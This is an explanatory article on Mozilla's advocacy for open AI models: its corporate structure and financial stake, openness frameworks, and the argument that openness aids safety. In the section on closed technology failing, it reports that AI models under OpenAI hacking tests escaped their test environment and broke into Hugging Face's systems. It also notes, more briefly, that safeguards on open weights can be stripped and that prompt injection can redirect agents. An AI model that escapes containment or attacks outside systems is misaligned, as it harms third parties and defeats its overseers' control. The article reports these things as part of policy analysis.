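# Mozilla.ai and Mozilla's case for openness in AI safety

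## The Mozilla Foundation, Mozilla.ai and Mozilla Ventures

Mozilla is an American group of non-profit organisations and companies, best known for the Firefox web browser. It began in 1998 as an open-source project, meaning that anyone may read, reuse and change its code. Since 2023 it has argued that releasing AI models openly helps make AI safe, and that safety does not require a few companies to keep their models to themselves. Mozilla also builds AI software and invests in AI start-ups, so it has a stake in the market it wants governments to protect.

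Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. A guardrail is a separate check that screens what goes into or comes out of a model.

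### Ownership, money and boards

The Mozilla Foundation, a charity founded in 2003, is at the top of the group. It owned the operating companies directly until June 2026. According to Mozilla's wiki, a new non-profit, Mozilla.org, now owns the companies and the Mozilla trademarks, sets strategy for the whole group and decides how much money each part gets. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board and includes Mozilla.org's finances in its accounts, while Mozilla.org funds the Foundation's operations with an annual grant. The two are hardly separate in practice, since five of the Foundation's six directors also sit on Mozilla.org's nine-member board.

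| Body | What it does | Started | Head in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | Grants, fellowships, community programmes | 2003 | Nabiha Syed |
| Mozilla.org | Owns the companies, allocates money, sets strategy | 2025, in full operation from June 2026 | Mark Surman |
| Mozilla Corporation | Makes Firefox | 2005 | Anthony Enzor-DeMeo |
| Mozilla Ventures | Invests in start-ups | 2022 | Mohamed Nanabhay |
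| Mozilla.ai | Makes AI tools, mainly for developers | 2023 | John Dickerson, at least until mid-year |

Firefox pays for most of this. In its annual report for 2025, Mozilla put Firefox-related income at $658.5 million for 2024 and the group's reserves at about $1.4 billion. It expected to spend about $650 million in 2026, around four fifths of it on established products such as Firefox and the Thunderbird email program, and the rest, roughly $130 million, on what Mozilla calls trustworthy, open source AI. That category includes consumer features, investments in start-ups and charitable grants, so Mozilla.ai receives only part of the $130 million.

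Mozilla.ai's board has two members, Surman and Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, according to Mozilla's page for the company. Krikorian joined the Foundation's board in 2023 and Mozilla.ai's in 2024, and for a time he sat on both. The Foundation now lists him as a former member, which leaves Surman as the only director the two boards share. Surman also appears on the leadership list of Mozilla Ventures. Mozilla.ai's two directors are also two of the three executives who coordinate the entire group. This overlap seems to limit the company's independence at board level, though Mozilla's description of its organisations as working with "a significant degree of independence" may well be true of daily business.

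### Mozilla.ai: from laboratory to vendor

Mozilla launched Mozilla.ai in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, with an initial $30 million. *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), the launch announcement, described it as a start-up and a community that would first work on tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, and on recommendation systems that do not misinform their users. Moez Draief, who had been an academic at Imperial College and the London School of Economics and a chief scientist in industry, became managing director. Surman sat on the first board with Karim Lakhani of Harvard and Navrina Singh, the founder of the AI governance company Credo AI.

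Safety was prominent in those early plans. In the Fortune opinion piece *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) proposed a "trust layer" on top of large language models. They also described work with researchers on algorithms that would help people tell when an AI system was making things up or being deceitful.

Jane Silber led the company after Draief, and John Dickerson took over in mid-March 2025. Dickerson had been a tenured professor at the University of Maryland and had co-founded ArthurAI, a company that monitors the performance of AI systems. In SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), he described the earlier Mozilla.ai as "more of a pure R&D lab" and said his task was to turn it into a business with revenue and outside investors. At that point the company had sought no money beyond Mozilla's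 $30 million. Dickerson planned to raise a first large round of venture capital in early 2026.

Mozilla.ai's output that year was mostly free software for developers, as its review *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai* (2025) shows. The any-llm library gives programmers a single way to call models from many providers, and any-guardrail does the same for guardrails. Lumigator helps teams compare models before choosing one. Mozilla.ai also adopted llamafile, which packs a language model into a single file that runs on the user's own computer. In October 2025 the company opened an early test version of its commercial product, an "Agent Platform" where office workers describe a task in ordinary language and AI agents carry it out. Dickerson had told SiliconANGLE that the platform would use the company's open-source components but would not itself be open source. Companies often fund open software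 this way, but it is awkward for one that promotes itself on openness.

Mozilla.ai now offers two main products, Otari and Octonous. Octonous performs tasks across the applications a customer connects to it. As *We’re building a future where AI works for you* explains, the customer chooses the underlying model and approves each action before it runs.

Otari is a gateway, a layer of software between an application and the models it calls. It applies the team's spending limits and access rules to each request, forwards the request to a provider, and can switch to another provider if the first one fails. *Otari*, the launch post, explains why it was built. Companies that sell closed models bundle them with extras such as web search and a safe place to run code, and a developer who moves to an open-weight model has to rebuild these. Otari supplies the extras to any model that can use them. Anyone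 can run the core software for free, and Mozilla.ai hosts a version for customers called Otari.ai.

Otari handles closed models as easily as open ones. Customers of the hosted service can use closed models without an account with the models' developers, and Mozilla.ai charges them per token, the unit of text that models read and write. This fits the aim of letting people switch, because a team that reaches every model through one gateway can easily leave a closed provider. But it also means Mozilla.ai charges for the use of closed models that Mozilla wants open ones to replace.

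Little of the original safety programme remains in the company's products. The launch post lists guardrails for Otari as a coming feature, and the main selling points are cost, privacy and freedom from dependence on one supplier. It is unclear who will lead the company. Mozilla's wiki named Dickerson as chief executive in mid-2026, but Mozilla's leadership page for the company lists a chief of staff and a vice-president of engineering, with no chief executive.

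### Mozilla Ventures and the signatures of 2023

The venture fund is slightly older than Mozilla.ai. Mozilla (2022) announced it on 2 November 2022 with an initial $35 million, led by Mohamed Nanabhay, who came from a fund that invests in independent news media. It buys small stakes in young companies and, when deciding whether to invest, formally weighs each one against the Mozilla Manifesto, the group's statement of principles. Mozilla reports that the fund had backed more than 50 start-ups by the end of 2025, ten of them in that year.

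The fund matters to the policy debate because of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. In this open letter, published in October 2023, Mozilla first set out its position at the head of a coalition. More than 1,800 people signed. Of the 82 signatories at the top of the list, eight give a Mozilla affiliation, including Surman, Nanabhay and Mozilla's co-founder Mitchell Baker. Others had ties to Mozilla that their entries do not show. Draief, then running Mozilla.ai, left his affiliation blank. Lakhani, from Mozilla.ai's first board, signed as a Harvard professor, and Nicole Wong, already a director of the Foundation, signed as a former US official. Krikorian signed under the name of his podcast and joined the Foundation's board later that year.

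Founders or staff of companies in the fund's portfolio signed too, and the dates of the investments matter here:

- **Lelapa AI** (Pelonomi Moiloa signed). Briter's *Mozilla Corporation*, an entry in an investment database, dates Mozilla's part in the company's first funding round to 2 February 2023, eight months before the statement.
- **Themis AI** (Elaheh Ahmadi). Mozilla Ventures carries an item on its blog about its backing of the company, placed below posts of May 2023. The investment therefore seems to have come before the statement as well.
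- **Flower Labs** (Daniel Beutel, Nicholas Lane and Taner Topal). Flower Labs (2024) named Mozilla Ventures among its investors when it announced a $20 million round in February 2024, four months after the statement. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the main online library of open models, invested in Flower too.
- **Fiddler AI** (Krishna Gade) and **Truepic** (Jeffrey McGregor). Nanabhay, in *Backing bold ideas*, counts both among the fund's investments two years after its launch. Whether the money came before or after October 2023 is uncertain.

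Two people from Hugging Face, which Mozilla now counts among its holdings, also signed. So Mozilla had probably invested in the companies of at least two signatories when they signed, and it had invested in those of several more within about a year. These signatures are poor evidence of independent support, but the overlap shouldn't be given much weight, because the people concerned are a tiny share of the total and a fund that looks for founders who share Mozilla's views will end up with founders who sign its letters.

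Three people from Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, signed Mozilla's joint statement on AI safety and openness in 2023, including co-founder Arthur Mensch. Mistral's business connection with Mozilla came much later. *Mozilla and Mistral* (Downes, 2026) describes the September 2026 agreement that made a Mistral model one of the options in Firefox's new AI panel.

### Who speaks for Mozilla on AI policy

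Mozilla.ai does not appear to have published a policy statement in its own name. The closest is the Fortune article from the launch, in which Draief and Surman supported publicly funded computing for researchers, start-ups and non-profits. Draief signed the Joint Statement in a personal capacity. Mozilla has mostly cited the company as an example. When Surman spoke to US senators at a forum on AI in late 2023, Mozilla named Mozilla.ai, alongside Mistral and the non-profit research groups AI2 and EleutherAI, as organisations working to bring competition to the field.

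The Foundation used to do much of the public campaigning. In November 2024 it cut 30% of its staff and, according to press reports, closed its advocacy division. Engadget (2024) confirmed that the division would end as a separate unit. Mozilla's spokesman Brandon Borrman denied that the Foundation had given up advocacy, and told reporters that it was still "a central tenet" (Silicon Republic, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*, 2024). The Foundation's list of teams for 2026 includes grantmaking, education, fundraising and the Mozilla Festival, but no team for advocacy or policy.

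Under the three-year plan of June 2025, Mozilla.org now coordinates public policy for every Mozilla body so that they approach governments together. Surman and Krikorian speak publicly for the group on this work. Surman made the case for open source AI to European and Canadian readers in June 2026, and on 20 August he published Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, a framework for deciding how open a model should be. Mozilla's *Raffi Krikorian* page carries the group's open source AI strategy and its first report on the state of the field. Surman and Krikorian are also the only board members of Mozilla.ai, which connects the company closely to Mozilla's policy work, although it has hardly any part in that work as an organisation.

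### What Mozilla stands to gain

Mozilla has a direct commercial interest in the survival of open models, and says so plainly in its planning documents. Mozilla's *Summary Portfolio Strategy* (2025) reports that about 85% of revenue depends on search, and that Mozilla expects search advertising to decline sharply as people turn to AI for answers. Mozilla plans to increase its income from everything other than search by 20% a year, from about $90 million in 2025 to roughly $155 million in 2028. It also wants at least three of its organisations to each earn more than $25 million a year from outside customers, up from one in 2025.

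Open source AI is one of three areas in which Mozilla hopes to grow. Its strategy lists three key assets for that part of the business: Mozilla.ai, the fund's stakes in more than ten open source AI companies, and the policy team, for the reputation it built "defending open source AI in 2024". One of the threats listed, "Open models disappear", is that the large American companies and Chinese developers stop releasing their models. Mozilla judges that this would leave its strategy "obsolete / outflanked".

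A law that stopped developers from publishing the weights of capable models could have much the same effect. It would shrink the supply of models for which Mozilla.ai builds tools, and probably lower the value of some of the fund's holdings. Surman does not hide the connection. In *Mozilla President* (June 2026), he called the rapid growth in the use of open models "a significant business opportunity" and argued in the next paragraph that transparency can make AI safe.

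Mozilla's commercial interest in openness has limits. Mozilla depends on Firefox for its income, and its income from AI is still mostly hoped for. Otari could keep selling access to closed models if open ones disappeared. The group's profits go back to its non-profit owners rather than to private shareholders. Mozilla had also promoted open-source software for more than twenty years before it had an AI company to protect, so it is not clear that the financial interest came before the belief in openness. Companies that sell access to closed models also have a commercial reason to favour rules that would keep free competitors off the market.

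## What Mozilla means by openness in AI

In ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly exact meaning because the source is clearly the code that programmers write. Anyone who has that code can find out why the program behaves as it does and build a changed version. An AI model has no single part like this. Developers write code to clean data and train the model, but its weights come from running that code on enormous datasets.

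People disagree about which part counts as the source. Some developers think of training as a kind of compilation, which makes the training data the source and the weights the output. Others reply that the weights are what people edit, because a developer can fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) without seeing the original data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) describes both positions without choosing between them. It also points out a practical difference from software, which is that fraudulent training data can't easily be removed from a finished model without retraining.

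A developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running the models, but it withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms, so specialists don't usually regard Llama as open source, even though some people call it that.

### The Columbia Convening

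On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people for a one-day workshop, the Columbia Convening. Participants were to work out what openness means for AI and, on the assumption that openness helps, how it can best support trustworthy and beneficial AI.

Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) names 44 participants. Eleven have a Mozilla affiliation, including two from Mozilla.ai and Nanabhay from Mozilla Ventures. The others include Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and people from IBM, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Nobody on the list is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the leading developers of closed models. The list does include critics of the open camp, including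 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who wrote *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* with Widder and Whittaker. The paper argues that vague claims of openness draw attention away from how few companies dominate the industry.

Mozilla published two summaries four weeks later. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, sorted existing definitions of openness into three groups. Some place a system on a gradient from closed to open, some give it a score such as "7 out of 9", and some set criteria that it either meets or fails. Marda also noted that the benefits of openness can depend on opening several parts together, since researchers might need a model's code, data and weights to reproduce it, for example. Participants left other matters for later, including a guide to which parts developers should open for which purpose. They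 also observed that data often stays closed because it is expensive or legally risky to share.

The policy summary *Policy Readout* (Tiwari, 2024) listed ten benefits of openness, among them outside audits, more competition and less dependence on a single supplier. It recommended public money for open research and standard definitions of openness. It also called for regulation, in the form of mandatory risk assessments for certain AI applications and independent audits that would eventually be required by law.

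### The framework of May 2024

The paper by Basdevant and colleagues followed in May. Six of its sixteen authors gave a Mozilla affiliation, and the others included LeCun and Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director. It covers systems whose weights people can at least download, and describes them in stages.

The description covers the model, whose main parts are datasets, code and weights. It also covers the system around the model, including the computing infrastructure the model runs on and the product built on it, such as a chatbot with its own interface and content filter. It lists documentation, licensing and safeguards as attributes that can apply to any part of the system. A developer can release each of these more or less openly.

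The framework gives reasons for opening each part. The table lists some of these reasons alongside the drawbacks that Tiwari recorded at the convening.

| Part | What opening it makes possible | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Outsiders can look for bias and toxic material, and see how the developer specialised the model | Personal data may leak; harmful content may spread |
| Code | Others can repeat the training or adapt the method at lower cost | Trade secrets may get out; attackers may reuse the tools |
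| Weights | Anyone can adapt the model, test it independently or study its internal workings | People may alter the model maliciously or exploit it |
| Documentation | Users learn what the model is for and how it did in tests | Readers may trust the system too much |
| Licence and release terms | Users know their rights; staged release gives testers time | Strict terms may deter safety research |
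| Safeguards | Outsiders can test guardrails and help improve them | Attackers may learn how to get around them |

As the table shows, "gradient" here means several separate scales. A developer can share its code freely but disclose little about its data, or publish everything under a licence that forbids commercial use. The framework has no formula for combining these scales, so it can describe how two systems differ but often can't rank them.

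Basdevant and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system in their framework, because they argue that a model alone lacks the context to judge whether a use is harmful. A request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether it comes from a supplier or a fraudster, but a service that checks its customers' accounts may be able to tell them apart. However, anyone who downloads the weights can build a system with no such checks. The paper lists the removal of guardrails as an open problem, and they concede in an appendix that a malicious user can cheaply undo a model's safety training once the weights are public. Judging the whole system is therefore sensible for a company's own chatbot, but much harder for a developer who releases weights to strangers.

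The framework deliberately sets no correct level of openness. It describes what a developer has released, and other organisations can add their own requirements. The paper illustrates this with the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three classes according to how many components their developers publish under suitable licences. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) have since defended a similar approach in the *Wisconsin Law Review*. They call openness "neither all or nothing nor inherently good or evil" and want the law to deal with it component by component.

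### What changed in the 2026 version

In 2026, *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a professional society for computing, published a new version of the paper, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, which Surman presented that August. Camille François of Columbia is now the first author, in place of Adrien Basdevant, a technology lawyer. The main claims are the same, and the new version repeats almost word for word that the framework contains no definitive list of requirements. The introduction puts more stress on terms that researchers, companies and governments can share.

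Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026), a summary from the institute that co-hosted the convening, lists governance among the things that can be more or less open, alongside data, code, weights and documentation. The 2024 framework had no category for governance. Surman also says governance structures help determine how risky a system is in practice.

The framework's presentation has also become more pointed. The 2024 paper reviewed gradients, scores and pass-or-fail definitions, and left room for groups such as the OSI to apply their own test. Surman, describing the framework for Mozilla, says it "treats openness as a gradient rather than a binary". That sounds like siding against the OSI, although the framework doesn't rule out a pass mark.

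### The Open Source Initiative's threshold

The OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify as open source AI, a system must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises the definition as requiring the developer to release the weights and code under open source licences, along with the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it.

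The data requirement was a compromise. Full datasets are often hard to share, so the OSI accepts a description of the data instead. Mozilla endorsed the result, and its *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* explains that the definition requires the key components needed to recreate a substantially equivalent system, without disqualifying many projects that are otherwise open. Mozilla acknowledged that some people would object to the treatment of data and said it was working to make open datasets more common.

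Mozilla supports a gradient for describing how open AI systems are and a threshold for calling them "open source". The two are compatible because a threshold can be set along a gradient. Maffulli put his name to the framework, while the OSI said in *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available* that it was "championing a binary approach".

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for in open-source AI. Confusingly, the ten points printed beside this result as "the OSI definition" come from the older definition for software, which has no requirement about training data. The report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code, which suggests that fuller releases are possible. That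 model was presumably not one of the sixteen.

### Two releases compared

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus, the Swiss model, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and they released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Three days later, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. News reports called both models open source.

| Part | Kimi K3 | Apertus |
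|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published, with intermediate versions saved during training |
| Training data | Undisclosed at launch | Published |
| Code | Three tools for training infrastructure | Full training code |
| Documentation | Detailed technical report | Documentation of the training process and datasets |
| Licence | Modified version of the permissive MIT licence | Permissive open source licence that allows commercial use |
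| Safeguards in use | Depend on whoever runs the model | Depend on whoever runs the model |

The details for K3 come mainly from Lv (2026), *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Moonshot said nothing about training data at launch. CSCS (2026) describes the openness of Apertus 1.5, and *Apertus*, a post on the OSI's forum about the first version, lists the intermediate weights and the licence.

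Moonshot published somewhat more than K3's weights, although K3 is often treated as a weights-only release. Companies can run K3 on their own machines and adapt it, and researchers can study its internals. But neither can check what data K3 was trained on, or whether that data included the questions used to test it. Both checks are possible with Apertus, which also seems to meet the OSI's definition of open source AI. K3 doesn't meet that definition unless Moonshot has described its training data in enough detail.

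A list of components does not show who can use them. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) criticise assessments of openness for this sort of gap and want assessors to ask who will reuse a system, for what purpose and under what conditions. The framework already partly addresses this by including infrastructure, and Basdevant and colleagues admit that expensive hardware can leave power with rich laboratories even when models are open.

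The comparison also doesn't show which release is safer. Apertus is easier to audit, but anyone can remove the safeguards from either model, and how much harm that could do depends on the model's capabilities, which the framework doesn't include.

### Does a gradient excuse "open-washing"?

Critics use the term "open-washing" for marketing a system as open while withholding parts that people need in order to examine or reuse it. Treating openness as a gradient may make this easier, since nearly every release is open to some degree. A contributor speaking for the OSI raised this complaint in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a forum discussion from before the OSI had settled its definition. The contributor told a researcher who had rated models by component that formalising degrees of openness plays "into the hands of the open washers". Companies want the open source label,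 the contributor argued, because it is worth money and because the EU's AI Act exempts open source AI from some obligations, so a system that is almost open source should fail to qualify.

In their framework, Basdevant and colleagues agree that open weights are not necessarily open source, so they want separate terms for open data, open weights and weights that are merely available. If a company has to say "open weights, undisclosed data, restricted commercial use", others can check its claim.

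This answer describes openness well, but it relies on companies choosing to be precise. It also doesn't help a regulator decide which developers get an exemption, since that requires a cutoff. Tiwari's recommendation of standard definitions suggests that the convening's participants recognised this.

Governments have since tried to combine the two approaches. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, declared that openness "exists on a spectrum" and divided it into four tiers. "Weights Available" covers models whose licences restrict use, and "Open Weights" covers those under a true open source licence. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and data, though a detailed description of the data is enough where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The top tier, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the data without exception.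 Apertus appears to belong in the top tier, while K3 falls into one of the two lowest, depending on whether Moonshot's changes to the MIT licence restrict use. The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft the declaration, though the declaration's rule on data is stricter than the OSI's own.

Mozilla uses "open" more loosely than the G7 does. It titled its report *The State of Open Source AI*, but a note inside defines "open" as having downloadable weights unless stated otherwise.

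## The claim that openness makes AI safer

Mozilla published its Joint Statement at the end of October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same week. Meta and Mistral, which both release open-weight models, attended the summit alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Mozilla still disliked the direction of the talks. A week later, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Surman and Camille François objected to the summit's reliance on self-regulation by AI companies and to hints that governments might license large language models. They also thought some people were using fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut down open source AI.

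The statement calls for openness and broad access to AI, for three purposes:

- to speed up independent research into what AI systems can do and how they cause harm
- to increase public scrutiny, partly by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large systems
- to make it easier for new developers to enter the field, if they focus on responsible AI.

The last of these is mainly about competition. It helps safety only if the newcomers are at least as careful as the companies they compete with.

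The signatories admit that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but they reply that closed technology has the same problems. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can protect against large-scale harm. This claim is fairly modest, since someone could accept it and still want the most dangerous models to stay closed. The closing line, that openness is "an antidote, not a poison", is a stronger claim.

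1,821 people signed. Signatories from outside Mozilla at the top of the list include the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. Researchers known for criticising the AI industry, such as Joy Buolamwini and Amba Kak, signed alongside Yann LeCun of Meta and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. No one at the top of the list gives OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an affiliation.

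The signatories say they hold "sometimes divergent" views, including on how developers should manage and release open source AI. Mozilla acknowledged a few months later that some people in the field prefer staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of general support for openness, but only weak evidence that the signatories favor publishing any particular model's weights.

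### The argument in steps

The case in the statement takes only a few sentences. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Closed technology also fails, because people abuse it and deploy it badly.
2. Outside access and scrutiny have made technology safer, most clearly in software.
3. AI is like software in this respect.
4. So openness makes AI safer.

The signatories never state the third premise. They move straight from what has happened with "technology" to what will happen with AI.

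There is good evidence for the first premise. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several closed models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the premise shows only that closed models can cause harm, not that they do so as often as open ones. Surman and François wrote in 2023 that proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused", but they gave no figures. Developers of closed models can also disable a model after it causes harm. OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved in the break-in. Developers of open models can't do this to weights that other people have already downloaded.

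Many security specialists accept the second premise. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites the American cybersecurity agency CISA on the long dispute over publishing security tools that attackers could also use. CISA describes a general consensus that publishing these tools does more good than harm, partly because attackers often get them anyway.

However, public code becomes safer only if somebody examines it closely. Firefox's code has been open from the start, and Mozilla pays outsiders who find flaws in it. Even so, Mozilla's engineers used AI to find a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one, according to the company's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anyone, including attackers, could have found those bugs in the meantime.

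### Is a model like software?

The third premise is the weakest. A programmer can often read a faulty line of code, see what is wrong and rewrite it. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, because there are billions of them and a single number rarely means anything by itself. Surman and François pointed out in 2023 that people had already caught critical bugs in AI development tools through open source, but those tools are ordinary software, so the example provides little evidence about weights.

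Supporters of openness can reply that researchers have other ways to examine a model once they have its weights. François and colleagues cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activity inside a model into simpler features, some of which people can interpret. They also cite representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and adjusting that activity, and credit it with an 18% improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. These methods are much less direct than reading source code, but outsiders could not use them through an ordinary chat service.

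Some safety tests need much less than the weights. To measure how well a filter ranks harmful text above harmless text, testers need the probability it assigns to each answer. According to the proceedings, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure service did not provide these probabilities. Their developers could have provided them without publishing anything else.

Research on training data makes a better case for openness. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), including researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some models, then attacked those models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times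 as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

This experiment required control over the training data, which an open-weight release alone does not provide. A closed laboratory could run it on its own models, but outsiders would have to trust the result. Because the team published its models, anyone can repeat the attacks or try stronger ones. That is close to the scrutiny the Joint Statement describes, although the models are far smaller than Kimi K3.

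### Access without public release

A developer can let outside researchers examine a closed model privately, so they don't always need a public release. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse how its models had behaved. The two groups published 91 pages, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

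The same example shows the weakness of access by invitation. OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. A developer that chooses its reviewers can also choose what they see, and it may not invite its harshest critics. Open weights avoid this problem and give researchers a fixed copy to study. The developer of a closed model can update it halfway through an experiment.

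But METR and Redwood most needed a record of what the models did during the incident, which publishing the weights would not have given them. An auditor with legal powers to demand logs and internal documents could learn more about a closed system than a researcher could from downloaded weights. Participants in Mozilla's first convening recommended independent audits that the law would eventually require. The scrutiny argument is therefore a strong argument for outside access but a weaker one for giving everybody the weights.

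A related objection is that weights are only one part of what people use. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its permissions, any guardrails and its harness, the software that controls what the model can see, remember and do. None of these come with the weights unless the developer adds them. Mozilla and its allies agree, and propose opening these other parts too. Much of their practical work since 2024 has been on them.

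### The second Columbia Convening

Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics held the second convening in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, with more than 45 participants. Mozilla's *Charging ahead on AI openness and safety* (2024) presented it as an official event leading up to the AI Action Summit in France the following February. Twelve people had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. Four of the twenty authors of the published proceedings are affiliated with Mozilla, and others are from Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI Now Institute. Google had nobody on the list for the first convening.

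The group produced a research agenda, a map of safety tools for open models and a plan for improving content filters. The agenda has five priorities:

- involving the communities that AI affects in the design of safety systems
- building content filters that will keep working as models change
- creating safety infrastructure that the whole field can share
- developing stronger safeguards for AI agents
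- widening the lists of harms that researchers look for.

François and colleagues conclude that openness "can enhance safety" through independent scrutiny, safeguards that many organisations control and oversight from more cultures. This is the judgement of a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia paid for, and the participants ran no experiment to test it. They also reported finding few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, and only limited defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

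The proceedings also describe a practical disadvantage of open models. Most closed models come with some guardrails built in, but a developer who downloads an open model often has to assemble them from tools that duplicate each other or don't work together. So an application built on an open model may well be less safe, at least at first, than one built on a closed service.

### Testing the guardrails

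Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library addresses part of this problem. Each guardrail normally takes input and returns results in its own format. With the library, a developer can write a policy, check a model's answers with one guardrail, and later switch to another without rewriting the application.

*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes Mozilla.ai's tests of such guardrails on advice for refugees. The work began with 120 pairs of scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers scored the models' answers on six criteria based on human rights, and found recurring failures such as unsafe referrals and missing disclaimers. The team turned these failures into guardrail policies in English and Farsi.

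The guardrails themselves often approved claims they had no means of checking, such as whether a charity existed or a law was still in force. They also gave different scores depending on whether the same policy was written in English or Farsi. The team proposed letting the guardrail search the web before giving its verdict.

At a conference in Montreal in June 2026, 35 participants compared guardrails with and without these tools on the same answers. The two versions agreed on 90% of verdicts. In one case, the search exposed a factual error that the guardrail without tools had missed. Tool use depended on the model acting as judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its tools an average of 4.1 times per run, and GPT-5 Nano used them 0.2 times. Participants picked their own scenarios, and the 90% agreement rate doesn't measure how often either version was right.

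Pakzad argues that guardrails deserve as much scrutiny as models, and that open ones make independent testing possible. The results support this, because the team found faults that a user of a secret filter would see only as unexplained refusals or bad answers. But both judges named in the results are closed models, so this kind of scrutiny needs an open policy and an open test, but apparently not open weights.

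### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for cyber defence. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines called SAFE (SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026)). The founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, lists Mozilla among the inaugural partners. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members at the launch (StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*). Google and OpenAI did sign a separate declaration supporting open-weight models at about the same time, but Anthropic had not (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). In September NVIDIA handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts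 open-source projects (The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*).

The alliance makes a narrower argument than the Joint Statement. NVIDIA says the world needs both closed and open models, and accepts that people can strip the safeguards from open ones. It mainly argues that defenders must be able to inspect, adapt and run capable AI on their own machines. It asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions on the most advanced ones.

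Members have contributed useful things, but most of these do not depend on open weights. HPE works on a standard for verifying the identity of AI agents. Microsoft has a harness in which several agents look for software bugs and debate what they find. NVIDIA's contribution includes a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit. All of these could also help people who use closed models. NVIDIA also sells the chips that companies need to run open models themselves, so it has a financial interest in supporting them.

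### Two cases from cyber defence

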